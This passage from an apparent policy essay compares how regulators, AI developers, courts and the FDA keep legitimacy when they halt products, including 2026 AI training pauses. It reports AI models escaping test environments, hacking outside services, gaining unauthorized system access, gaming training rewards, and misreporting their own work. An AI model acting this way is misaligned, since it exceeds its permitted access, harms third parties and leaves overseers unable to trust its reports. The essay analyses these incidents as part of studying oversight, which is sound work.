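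Opposition parties called on the board to resign, and it refused. The authority's secretary-general resigned the same month, after an attempt to obtain data about employees' emails became public. Staff also demanded that the board step down. In January 2026 prosecutors in Rome placed all four board members under investigation for suspected embezzlement and corruption, and financial police searched the offices. Board members denied wrongdoing, and one of them resigned within days.

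The Meta allegation was that the Garante had been too lenient with a technology company, and none of these accusations was that it had stopped too many AI systems. Its AI orders did annoy at least one senior minister, though, and a court reportedly overturned the fine that followed.

The Garante's orders against AI systems may also have reduced its influence. It had asked to supervise AI under the EU's new AI law, but in September 2025, before the scandal, a statute gave the main role to two agencies closer to the government. Ministers may have found the Garante too aggressive or simply preferred agencies they could control, and the decision doesn't show which.

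The scandal is more likely to affect the authority's future AI orders than to have resulted from its past ones. A company facing a ban can now question the board's honesty as well as its legal reasoning. Surveys could show whether the public also links the scandal to the AI orders, but no known survey of trust in the Garante covers both the ChatGPT order and the scandal.

### Cruise and the missing part of the story

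The Cruise suspension followed an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

The next day, Cruise met officials from the DMV, which licenses driverless cars in California. The DMV said Cruise showed them video only up to the car's first stop, and that the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits immediately and with no end date. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe enough for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

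Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by the company later found that staff had tried to play all of it at meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection had interfered. Employees who knew about the dragging failed to mention it. The firm blamed poor leadership and hostility towards the regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false accident report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

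The consequences for Cruise went far beyond the order. The company stopped driverless operations across the United States two days after the suspension, and its chief executive resigned in November 2023. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

The affair did fairly little damage to the reputation of California's regulators, although they could easily have been blamed for approving Cruise. Less than two months before the accident, the state's Public Utilities Commission had allowed Cruise and its competitor Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of city officials. Cruise's failure to mention the dragging shifted attention from that decision to the company's honesty.

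The suspension also left Waymo free to operate, and in March 2024 the commission let it expand to Los Angeles and places south of San Francisco. The DMV therefore punished one operator without depriving people of the technology, whereas many Fable 5 users lost the most powerful model available to them. In 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would let it take smaller steps before suspending a permit, such as limiting a fleet's size or where it may drive.

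National surveys show no lasting rise in fear of self-driving vehicles. The American Automobile Association found that 68% of US drivers were afraid of riding in one in early 2023, 66% in early 2024 and 61% in early 2025. These surveys covered the whole country and asked about the cars, so they don't measure trust in the DMV, but they suggest that stopping one company's system need not make people more afraid of all similar systems.

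### The cases compared

| | Fable 5, United States | ChatGPT, Italy | DeepSeek, Italy | Cruise, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export controls, newly applied to model access | EU data protection law | EU data protection law | State permit rules for driverless cars |
| Notice | Reported 90-minute demand by phone, then an order with immediate effect | Immediate effect | Questions two days before the order | Immediate effect, 22 days after the accident |
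| Published evidence | None from the government; the press obtained the letter | Order with legal reasons | Order with legal reasons | Grounds for suspension, including disputed claims about a video |
| Appeal | Anthropic negotiated; a customer sued | Available in court; OpenAI negotiated | Available in court | Administrative hearing available |
| Duration | 18 days | About four weeks | No announced end | Driverless service never resumed |
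| Outcome | Improved safeguard and privately agreed terms | Published conditions, then return; later fine reportedly annulled | App removed from Italian stores | Company closed its robotaxi business |
| Measured public reaction | No poll found | Brief fall in programmers' output and attempts to evade the block; no survey of trust | None found | Fear of self-driving cars fell slightly nationwide; no survey of trust in the DMV |

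Speed alone does not explain the broad criticism of the Fable 5 order. The Garante and the DMV also acted with immediate effect, but they told the public what the companies had allegedly done wrong and used powers written for the kind of product or conduct they were judging. People could disagree with the ChatGPT order after reading it, but they had to guess what the government knew before they could assess the Fable 5 order.

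Visible harm also made a difference. The Cruise accident had a victim, so no one could dismiss the suspension as a response to an imaginary risk. The ChatGPT order followed a data leak, although its broader claims about training data were open to dispute. Nobody reported an attack using Fable 5. An authority that acts before any harm occurs may be doing its job better than one that waits for an accident, but to persuade the public it has to provide the evidence that an accident would otherwise supply.

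These comparisons involve few cases, and other differences could explain the reactions. The DMV could suspend Cruise's permits under existing rules, while the Commerce Department had no specific law for withdrawing an AI model. Anthropic could also contest the official account much more easily than Cruise could, because it could test other models on the same tasks and publish the results.

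## Developers that halt their own models

A developer can stop its own model without a special law, a court or a negotiation. It also knows far more about the model than any regulator. But it earns money from the model and controls most of what outsiders learn about the danger, so the public has to judge the company's motives along with its decision. Most Americans already distrust the leaders of AI companies.

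A pause can be a sign of caution, an admission that the company lost control, or advertising for a model supposedly powerful enough to frighten its developers. More than one of these can be true, since a careful company that has lost control of a model ought to pause, and the publicity may still help its sales.

### When a pause is credible

Economists call an action a costly signal if it reveals something about the people who take it because others would find it too expensive to copy. Suppose a pause improves a company's reputation by an amount worth *b* and costs it *c* in delayed sales and research. A careless company pauses only if *b* is greater than *c*. A cautious company also cares about the harm it might prevent, worth *h*, so it pauses if *b* + *h* is greater than *c*. A pause therefore shows that a company is cautious only if

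b < c < b + h

Suppose the reputational gain from a pause is worth $50 million and the harm it prevents $200 million (both figures are invented). A pause costing $10 million doesn't show whether a company is cautious, because a careless one would make it too. Only a cautious company would pause at a cost of $150 million, and neither would at $300 million.

The public can't see *c*, and it may be smaller than it seems. A company loses little by stopping a training run that was already going badly. A company that pauses alone also gives its rivals time to catch up, so an industry-wide pause costs each company less. Joint pauses might do more for safety, but they reveal less about any single developer. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly warned that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could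 preserve their lead. In that case, a pause might even be profitable for them.

Some evidence of why a company paused its model is harder to fake than a statement of concern. The company looks more cautious if it published the trigger for the pause in advance, gave up something valuable, and let an outsider check the repairs before restarting the model. When a company admits that it paused a model because it lost control, the pause normally follows an incident, and the company discloses details that embarrass it. An announcement that dwells on the model's abilities and builds up to a product launch looks more like advertising.

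### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Both companies then halted parts of their work, much of it reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

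| When in 2026 | Developer | What it halted or discarded | Stated reason | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Three days of training on the model Mythos Preview | The model had learned to game its rewards | 31 August |
| April, for about a month | Anthropic | All changes to the tasks used in RL | Staff could not check faulty tasks fast enough | 31 August |
| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and riskier RL tasks for several weeks | Unauthorized access during tests | 31 August |
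| After the July attack, for two weeks | OpenAI | RL on models intended for release | The attack, and the hacking ability of its unreleased model Astra | 18 August |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | It wanted more evidence of safe behaviour | 18 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | RL and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Within a week; it announced the restart on 23 October |
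| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | The same day |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a published set of rules that the company wrote for itself, requires stronger safeguards for any model that reaches "Critical" cybersecurity capability. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its Astra model might be at that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework requires.

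OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount. It estimates that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Smaller training runs continued. *Slamming on the Brakes* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

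Liu also quotes online sceptics who asked whether AI companies would start blaming safety for disappointing training runs. At the time, investors were reportedly unhappy with OpenAI's growth, and its quarterly operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. This pressure makes a real delay more expensive and so more convincing, but it also gives a company more reason to want an excuse.

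The announcement of Astra's return looked more like marketing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said that the large training run had restarted and that Astra was the first model the company rated Critical. It reported a perfect score on a test of writing exploits and said the model would be available soon. It also included useful safety results. In one test, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI ran the tests on its own model, so readers had to trust the company on safety, the most important question.

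OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest to dismiss as advertising. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done. Few customers would find that attractive. Even so, OpenAI may have given up little by shelving the model. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, the company had added two other models to its range the week before and promised more soon. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that the announcement also came a day before AI executives met the president.

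OpenAI largely decided for itself when the September pause could end. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that AI agents in its own tests had escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. It did not announce the restart until three weeks afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The non-profits METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a separate review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

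In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that some of its staff had wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. During the April freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

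The February and April measures could not have been advertising when Anthropic took them, because nobody outside the company knew about them. By the logic of signalling theory, a secret pause does not improve a company's reputation, so the company must have had another reason to stop. But it can choose later which secret pauses to reveal, and outsiders never hear about the times it decided to carry on.

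Late disclosure also distorts comparisons between companies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as diverging, because Anthropic had said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused part of its training. A partial pause is compatible with Anthropic's earlier statement, but readers in mid-August could easily have thought that only OpenAI had slowed down.

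The most likely explanation for most of these pauses is genuine caution after failures of control. It is unclear whether either company gave up enough to prove that its caution was genuine.

### Why polls cannot isolate the effect of a pause

Polls from these months cannot show whether the pauses increased trust. When Quinnipiac asked Americans in September how much they trusted AI company leaders, respondents could have been reacting to the hacking incidents, the pauses, Astra's launch or the industry leaders' calls for a slowdown. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) also described widespread distrust of technology executives, but it appeared two days after OpenAI announced its August pause, too soon for most surveys to detect any effect.

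An incident might have lowered trust and the pause that followed might have partly restored it, but a poll would record only the net change. Some people may also have first heard about an incident from news of the pause, which would make the pause seem alarming. The vaccine researchers could compare countries that suspended a vaccine with countries that didn't, but OpenAI's pauses applied everywhere at once.

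An experiment could separate the effect of a company's pause on public trust from the effect of the incident that prompted it. Researchers could tell one random group about the incident alone, a second about the incident and the pause, and a third about the incident and a government order. Any difference in trust between the first two groups would be due to the pause. No known experiment has done this for the 2026 pauses.

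### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Withdrawing a model, unlike pausing a training run, can cause users grief. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users complained that they had lost a friend or a creative partner, and that GPT-5 seemed cold. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, but free users did not get it back.

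OpenAI had presented the change as a simplification of its product, so it did not test how people react to a safety measure. But there were safety reasons to worry about GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI had reversed an update that made the model excessively flattering, and plaintiffs later alleged in lawsuits that the model had encouraged users' suicidal thoughts. The warmth some users valued was closely related to the behavior its critics considered dangerous.

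On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that could still have been several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, when OpenAI was due to retire it from the service completely.

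The second attempt may have succeeded because users had six months to adjust and newer models offered more control over tone, or because fewer people were left to object. OpenAI's figures are consistent with both explanations.

Someone who thinks a stop order is a false alarm might change their mind after reading the test results, but a user who regards the model as a companion may accept every result and still want it back. Users this attached are too few to show up much in national polls, but they can protest loudly enough to make a company reverse its decision overnight. A public authority that withdrew a companion chatbot would face similar anger, and would probably find it harder to back down without looking weak.

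### Boards and trusts that are meant to bind management

OpenAI's board made the best-known attempt to overrule an AI company's management. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

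OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal agreed, according to OpenAI's summary, but concluded that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about product safety, had caused it. The board also gave employees and investors almost no reason to take its side. The case therefore shows little about how staff would react to a well-explained safety decision. It does show that a board's formal independence gives it little power if employees and investors can stop the company from functioning.

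OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. That September it reorganised the committee without him, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter. When the company restructured in October 2025, agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California strengthened the committee's position and its power to halt a release. These agreements give the committee more legal protection than most company bodies have.

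The committee is not known to have blocked any model that management wanted to release. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September do not mention the committee, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, publicly explained why GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. The committee may have decided the outcome privately, but it can't earn public trust for decisions the public doesn't know it made.

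Such a committee also depends on employees who are willing to report bad news. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who wrote to its safety oversight groups that the dismissals had discouraged open discussion. According to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI replied that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it never dismisses people for raising concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher.

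Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because neither side has published the full evidence. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers. His impression comes from people who follow AI closely, not from a survey, but it suggests that OpenAI gets little benefit of the doubt.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has only indirect control over the company's models. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of its board but cannot stop a model themselves. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust has never publicly overruled management, which may mean that the two agree or that they settle disagreements in private.

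Anthropic's pledge to pause was easier to change than the trust. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

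Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop alone, less careful ones will take the lead and the world may become more dangerous. This is a serious argument, but it also means that the new policy allows Anthropic to continue when competition is closest and a pause would set it back most, which is when pausing would best demonstrate its caution. In August Anthropic paused some training anyway, and it has called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together.

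### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content moderation decisions, provides the longest record of a company submitting to a body it created. The board has issued decisions since January 2021. Meta must follow its orders to remove or restore particular posts, but not its policy recommendations. The board has no power to shut down an AI model.

Meta funds the board through a separate trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trust stops the company from cutting off funds after a single unwelcome decision, but the board's survival still depends on Meta's willingness to pay again. Wong notes in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that this funding raises doubts about the board's independence and that some people see it as a public relations exercise.

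Meta has generally obeyed the binding decisions. In December 2025 the board reported that the company had also implemented or was implementing about three-quarters of its more than 300 recommendations. That figure is respectable, but it gives equal weight to a clearer notice to users and a change that limits what Meta can do.

In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts. The board also depends on Meta for information. In 2021 it complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment.

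On 7 January 2025 Meta made its biggest recent change without the board, ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxing its rules on hateful speech. In April the board criticised the company for acting hastily and outside its normal procedure, but could not reverse the policy. Olson calls the board "largely toothless", which fairly describes its power over Meta's strategy but not its power over individual posts.

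There is some evidence that a panel like this can gain public acceptance. Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and randomly varied who had supposedly made them. People considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries of users, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. The study concerned individual posts, so it can't show whether people would accept a panel's decision to withdraw a model they used every day.

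### How much legitimacy a company body can earn

Speed is the best argument for company bodies. OpenAI expects its staff to stop a suspicious activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an urgent alert. A government agency could not react that quickly to a problem inside a private training run, and might not know that the run existed. Wong also says self-regulation is more agile and creative than government.

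But companies know less about their models than this argument assumes. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the July incidents. Outside researchers might have missed it too, but the admission makes it harder to argue that the public should defer to companies because they have the best access to their models.

Better procedures would not fully solve the problem either, because they would not settle Abiri's question of why the company should hold the power at all. This hardly matters for most pauses, since a company needs little public permission to stop training its own model.

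A developer needs a much better justification for keeping a dangerous model running than for halting it, because the model may harm people who never agreed to the risk. The legitimacy of a company's internal oversight body therefore depends at least as much on the models it allows as on those it stops, and the public seldom hears why it allowed them. A company could publish those decisions and let outsiders check them, but as long as it can rewrite the rules or replace the people who apply them, the public has good reason to want someone outside the company to make the final decision.

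## How courts and drug regulators keep support while overruling others

Courts strike down laws that elected politicians passed, and drug regulators keep medicines from patients who want them. The US Supreme Court and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have done this for generations and still have the power to do it. Political scientists attribute the Court's standing mainly to a loyalty people acquire before they hear of any particular case, and the FDA's to its reputation for stopping dangerous drugs. This research doesn't concern AI, and a new body overseeing AI would start without either advantage.

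### Why a court can afford unpopular rulings

The political scientists James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira attribute the Supreme Court's resilience to a "positivity bias". Americans learn early in life that courts are fairer and less political than other institutions. When they later follow a controversial case, they see judges in robes, a majestic building and officials who defer to the bench, and these symbols remind them of that lesson. The losing side dislikes the ruling but still thinks the Court was entitled to make it. In WashU's *Post-Dobbs, Supreme Court’s legitimacy at risk* (2022), Gibson says that even *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, did not undermine public support for the Court.

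Lost support for the Court may also return. Anger at a ruling fades as news coverage declines, but people still believe in the rule of law, and this belief gradually restores their support. Political scientists call this values-based regeneration.

*On the Ideological Foundations of Supreme Court Legitimacy in the American Public* (Bartels and Johnston, 2013) found that people who saw a wide gap between their own views and the Supreme Court's considered the Court less legitimate. This challenged the view that a single ruling can hardly hurt the Court, which *Ideology, the Affordable Care Act Ruling, and Supreme Court Legitimacy* (Johnston, Hillygus and Bartels, 2014) called the received wisdom. Bartels and Johnston argued that earlier studies had measured disagreement badly because they assumed that the Court was conservative and that only liberals had reason to be unhappy with it. Those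 studies therefore counted conservatives as satisfied even if they were angry at the Court for being too liberal. Bartels and Johnston instead compared each person's views with that person's own perception of the Court.

They also reported an experiment in which dissatisfaction with one decision substantially lowered the Supreme Court's perceived legitimacy. These findings broke sharply with earlier research, and Gibson and Nelson (2015) disputed them in *Is the U.S. Supreme Court's Legitimacy Grounded in Performance Satisfaction and Ideology?*

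If Gibson is right, a body that has to make unpopular decisions can draw on its goodwill and wait for that goodwill to recover. If Bartels and Johnston are right, people keep revising their opinion of the body, much as the public did with the invented AI agency, and it stays legitimate only if its decisions disappoint different people at different times.

### The abortion ruling of 2022

Public support for the Court faced its hardest recent test in June 2022, when the ruling in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* ended the constitutional right to abortion after almost half a century. UVA Law reports that Gibson's data showed 63% of the public disapproved.

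In *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, Gibson (2024) compared five national surveys that asked the same three questions about loyalty to the Supreme Court as an institution. The table shows the share of people who answered none of them in the Court's favour.

| Survey | No supportive answer |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 31.5% |
| December 2020 | 31.4% |
| March 2021 | 25.5% |
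| July 2022, just after the ruling | 45.0% |
| February 2023 | 40.7% |

The Court's average score was significantly lower in 2023 than in 2020, but chance could explain the slight recovery after July 2022. Gibson, who had spent decades documenting the Court's resilience, concluded that the damage had lasted at least six months. Each survey had different respondents, so he couldn't tell who had changed their minds.

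Gibson also saw signs that support might be rebuilding. By 2023, people's opinion of the ruling predicted their support for the Court much less well than it had in 2022. Their belief in the rule of law and other democratic values predicted it strongly, and adding three measures of these values to his model raised the share of variation in support that it explained from 26% to 44%. This pattern would be expected if democratic values were restoring support. But Gibson had no measure of the same values from July 2022, so he could not tell whether their link to support had weakened and then recovered or had been strong all along.

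Davis and Hitt (2026), in *Supremely Polarizing*, followed the same people from May 2022 to April 2024 and added other surveys from 2012 to the end of 2024. They measured the US Supreme Court's legitimacy on a scale from 0 to 1 with six questions, including whether the Court should be less independent. Democrats and Republicans differed little until 2016, but by September 2020 Democrats scored 0.11 lower than Republicans. Democrats' scores then fell by 0.13 by May 2022, when a draft of the abortion ruling leaked, and by another 0.07 by June.

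So about two-thirds of this fall came before the final ruling, although the first part of the comparison combines surveys from two projects. Davis and Hitt think legitimacy suffers when the same social group is disappointed repeatedly, and they don't attribute the fall to any one decision. Republican senators had blocked President Obama's nominee in 2016 and confirmed three of President Trump's, and Democrats then lost one major case after another.

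Republicans' support for the Court did not change significantly after it issued a ruling their party had long wanted. Over the two years of the panel, most people in both parties lowered their ratings of the Court's legitimacy: 77% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans according to the text, or 81% and 79% when calculated from the counts printed with the chart. Most of the declines were modest, but random variation in answers would have produced about as many rises as falls. Perhaps an AI agency should not expect gains in support among people who favor an order to offset its losses among those who oppose it.

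*Has the Supreme Court become just another political branch?* (Levendusky and colleagues, 2024) used eight waves of panel data and 18 national surveys over two decades. It found little partisan division over the Court in the earlier years and clear division in 2022 and 2023. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Politicians in robes*, Levendusky says there was no real evidence of polarization before the abortion ruling. Davis and Hitt date the split earlier, but they rely on a single survey from 2020, so it is unclear when it began. Both studies found a partisan split that extends to the Court's legitimacy.

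The gap between the parties had not closed by the end of 2024. In the latest surveys in Davis and Hitt's series, from September and December of that year, Democrats' support was still near its lowest point, while Republicans' was close to its early-2010s level.

### Disliking the Court and wanting to curb it

Gallup found in July 2025 that 39% of Americans approved of the way the Court was doing its job, the lowest figure in the series up to then. Approval was 75% among Republicans and 11% among Democrats. But approval measures only specific support.

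Davis and Hitt's six questions come closer to measuring whether people want to weaken the Court, but they are imperfect. One is only about whether the Court gets too mixed up in politics, and people could agree that it does without wanting to change anything. Questions about particular reforms are a better guide. In polls over the past decade, an average of over 60% of Democrats supported adding justices, while Republicans strongly opposed it. Term limits had the broadest support. They were popular with Democrats, and more Republicans favoured than opposed them. They would change how long justices serve but not the Court's power to overrule politicians.

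After the 2024 election, Davis and Hitt asked people about both reforms. People with stronger diffuse support for the Court were more likely to oppose them. Democrats who approved of the Court's recent work were also more likely to oppose them, but approval made no difference among Republicans. Davis and Hitt conclude that the Court's remaining goodwill is probably enough to prevent reform. Partisan division also protects the Court, because reformers need more votes than one dissatisfied party can supply.

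This protection depends little on principle. In their book *Curbing the Court* (2020), Bartels and Johnston argued that people will back limits on the Court when the limits serve their political goals. Davis and Hitt found something similar in an experiment with 4,075 people, who read about an invented ruling on whether a state could close polling places. On a five-point scale, participants' agreement with a ruling that made voting harder was 0.75 points lower when it benefited the other party than when it benefited their own. The gap was very large among people who professed strong support for the rule of law.

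### How the FDA turned caution into power

The FDA has no equivalent of judges' robes, and few Americans learn about it as children. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that its power comes mainly from its reputation. He defines reputation as what several audiences believe about an organisation's abilities, intentions, history and mission, according to the reference entry *Organizational Reputation*. The FDA's audiences include congressional committees, drug companies, doctors and patients. If a company expects most of them to side with the agency, it has good reason to comply with an informal request, and the agency rarely has to use its formal powers. In Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter says the general public believes that the agency has kept it safe and "generally 'gets it right'".

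Congress made the FDA the gatekeeper for new drugs before the agency had much of a reputation. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The FDA's great public success came with thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. An American company applied to sell it in 1960. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, despite repeated pressure from the company. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed thousands of children worldwide but only a small number in the United States, where the company had distributed samples for testing.

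Newspapers made Kelsey a national heroine in the summer of 1962, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The table of contents of *Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2010) describes these years as the time when the agency's reputation and power "crystallized".

Thalidomide was a rare case of prevention that the public could see, because the drug had harmed people in countries that allowed it. Kelsey was also somewhat lucky. Her first specific worry was nerve damage in adults, which led her to ask whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. The agency's reputation gained from a disaster she had not predicted, although her insistence on better evidence kept the drug off the market.

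The painkiller Vioxx damaged the FDA's reputation. The agency approved the drug in 1999, and millions of Americans took it. The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA had not ordered the withdrawal, and one of its own safety scientists, David Graham, told a Senate committee that the agency was incapable of protecting the country against another Vioxx. Congress still responded to the failure by giving the FDA stronger powers over drugs already on sale, in 2007. Lawmakers evidently still wanted a drug regulator, much as Americans who distrust their government still want AI regulated.

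According to the publisher's summary of the book, Carpenter considers reputation a constraint on the FDA as well as the source of its power. An agency that has approved a drug has a stake in its safety, so withdrawing the drug means admitting a mistake. Graham complained that the officials who had approved a drug had too much say over whether to act against it later.

*Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praised Carpenter's history but found it less useful for understanding what motivates regulators. One difficulty is that reputation can explain opposite decisions. A slow approval may protect the FDA's standing with safety advocates, while a fast one may protect its standing with patients, so the theory needs to predict which audience will matter most. The evidence is also mainly historical, and it shows more about how Congress and companies treated the FDA than about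 what the public thought.

### Why a bad drug draws more blame than a late one

A drug regulator is easier to blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. The victims of a harmful drug have names, their doctors can identify the cause, and journalists can find the official who signed the approval. Delaying a good drug also means that some patients die who would have lived, but nobody can say which ones, and their families may never learn that the drug existed. Alexander Schmidt, who led the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could find no case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug.

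A simple calculation shows how this affects decisions. Let *p* be the probability that a drug is harmful. An official who wants to avoid blame approves the drug only if

p × (blame for approving a harmful drug) < (1 − p) × (blame for delaying a good one)

Suppose, with invented figures, that approving a harmful drug draws nine times as much blame as delaying a good one. An official who wants to minimize blame will then approve only drugs that are less than 10% likely to be harmful. If the two mistakes did equal damage to patients, the right limit would be 50%, so the official would reject many drugs worth approving.

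Patients' groups changed the calculation by publicizing the harm that delay caused. AIDS activists in the 1980s knew they were dying and which drugs the FDA was reviewing, and they could say so on television. In October 1988, more than a thousand of them protested at the agency's headquarters near Washington. The FDA widened access to unapproved drugs, and in 1992 it introduced accelerated approval, which lets it act on early signs that a drug works and requires companies to confirm the benefit later. In the calculation, tripling the blame for delay raises the official's limit from 10% to 25%.

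Organised patients can also make it harder to take a drug away. The FDA gave Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008, but later trials did not show that it helped these patients live longer. When the agency moved to revoke the approval, it faced women at a public hearing in 2011 who believed the drug was keeping them alive and pleaded for the approval to stay. The FDA revoked it that November. Avastin stayed on the market for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer.

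### The deadlines and the dispute over them

Congress also pushed the FDA to review drugs faster. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund more FDA reviewers, and the agency promises to finish reviews by set dates. Since 1997 the usual target has been ten months, or six for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

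In a 2008 study in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline, and that those drugs later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company would withdraw the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and the odds that it would need the most serious kind of label warning were 4.4 times as high. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the estimate for withdrawals was very imprecise, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 27.8.

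FDA officials, including Clark Nardinelli, contested the study the same year. There were so few withdrawals that classifying a handful of drugs differently could change the result considerably. Reviewers also clear easy cases early and spend longest on drugs with worrying data, so the riskiest drugs may reach the deadline even if it makes no one careless. This could explain part of the pattern.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) re-examined the question using data from a longer period. Drugs approved just before a deadline again had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. To address the problem of difficult drugs, the researchers also compared drugs that were alike in other measured respects, but this matching cannot account for doubts that reviewers never recorded. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees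 suggested that hurried reviewers spent too little time on labels and plans for managing risk. The researchers linked the later safety problems to tens of thousands of additional hospitalizations, adverse reactions and deaths.

An agency might hurry even if it cares about its reputation, because anyone can see a missed deadline and Congress can quickly punish it by cutting funds. A poor decision may take years to be discovered, if it ever is. Patients' groups had campaigned for faster drug reviews, which were supposed to benefit their members, but those members also took the drugs and so faced the risks of a poor decision. A government that set an AI agency a short deadline for testing each model could create the same pressure to hurry.

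### What an AI body could take from either model

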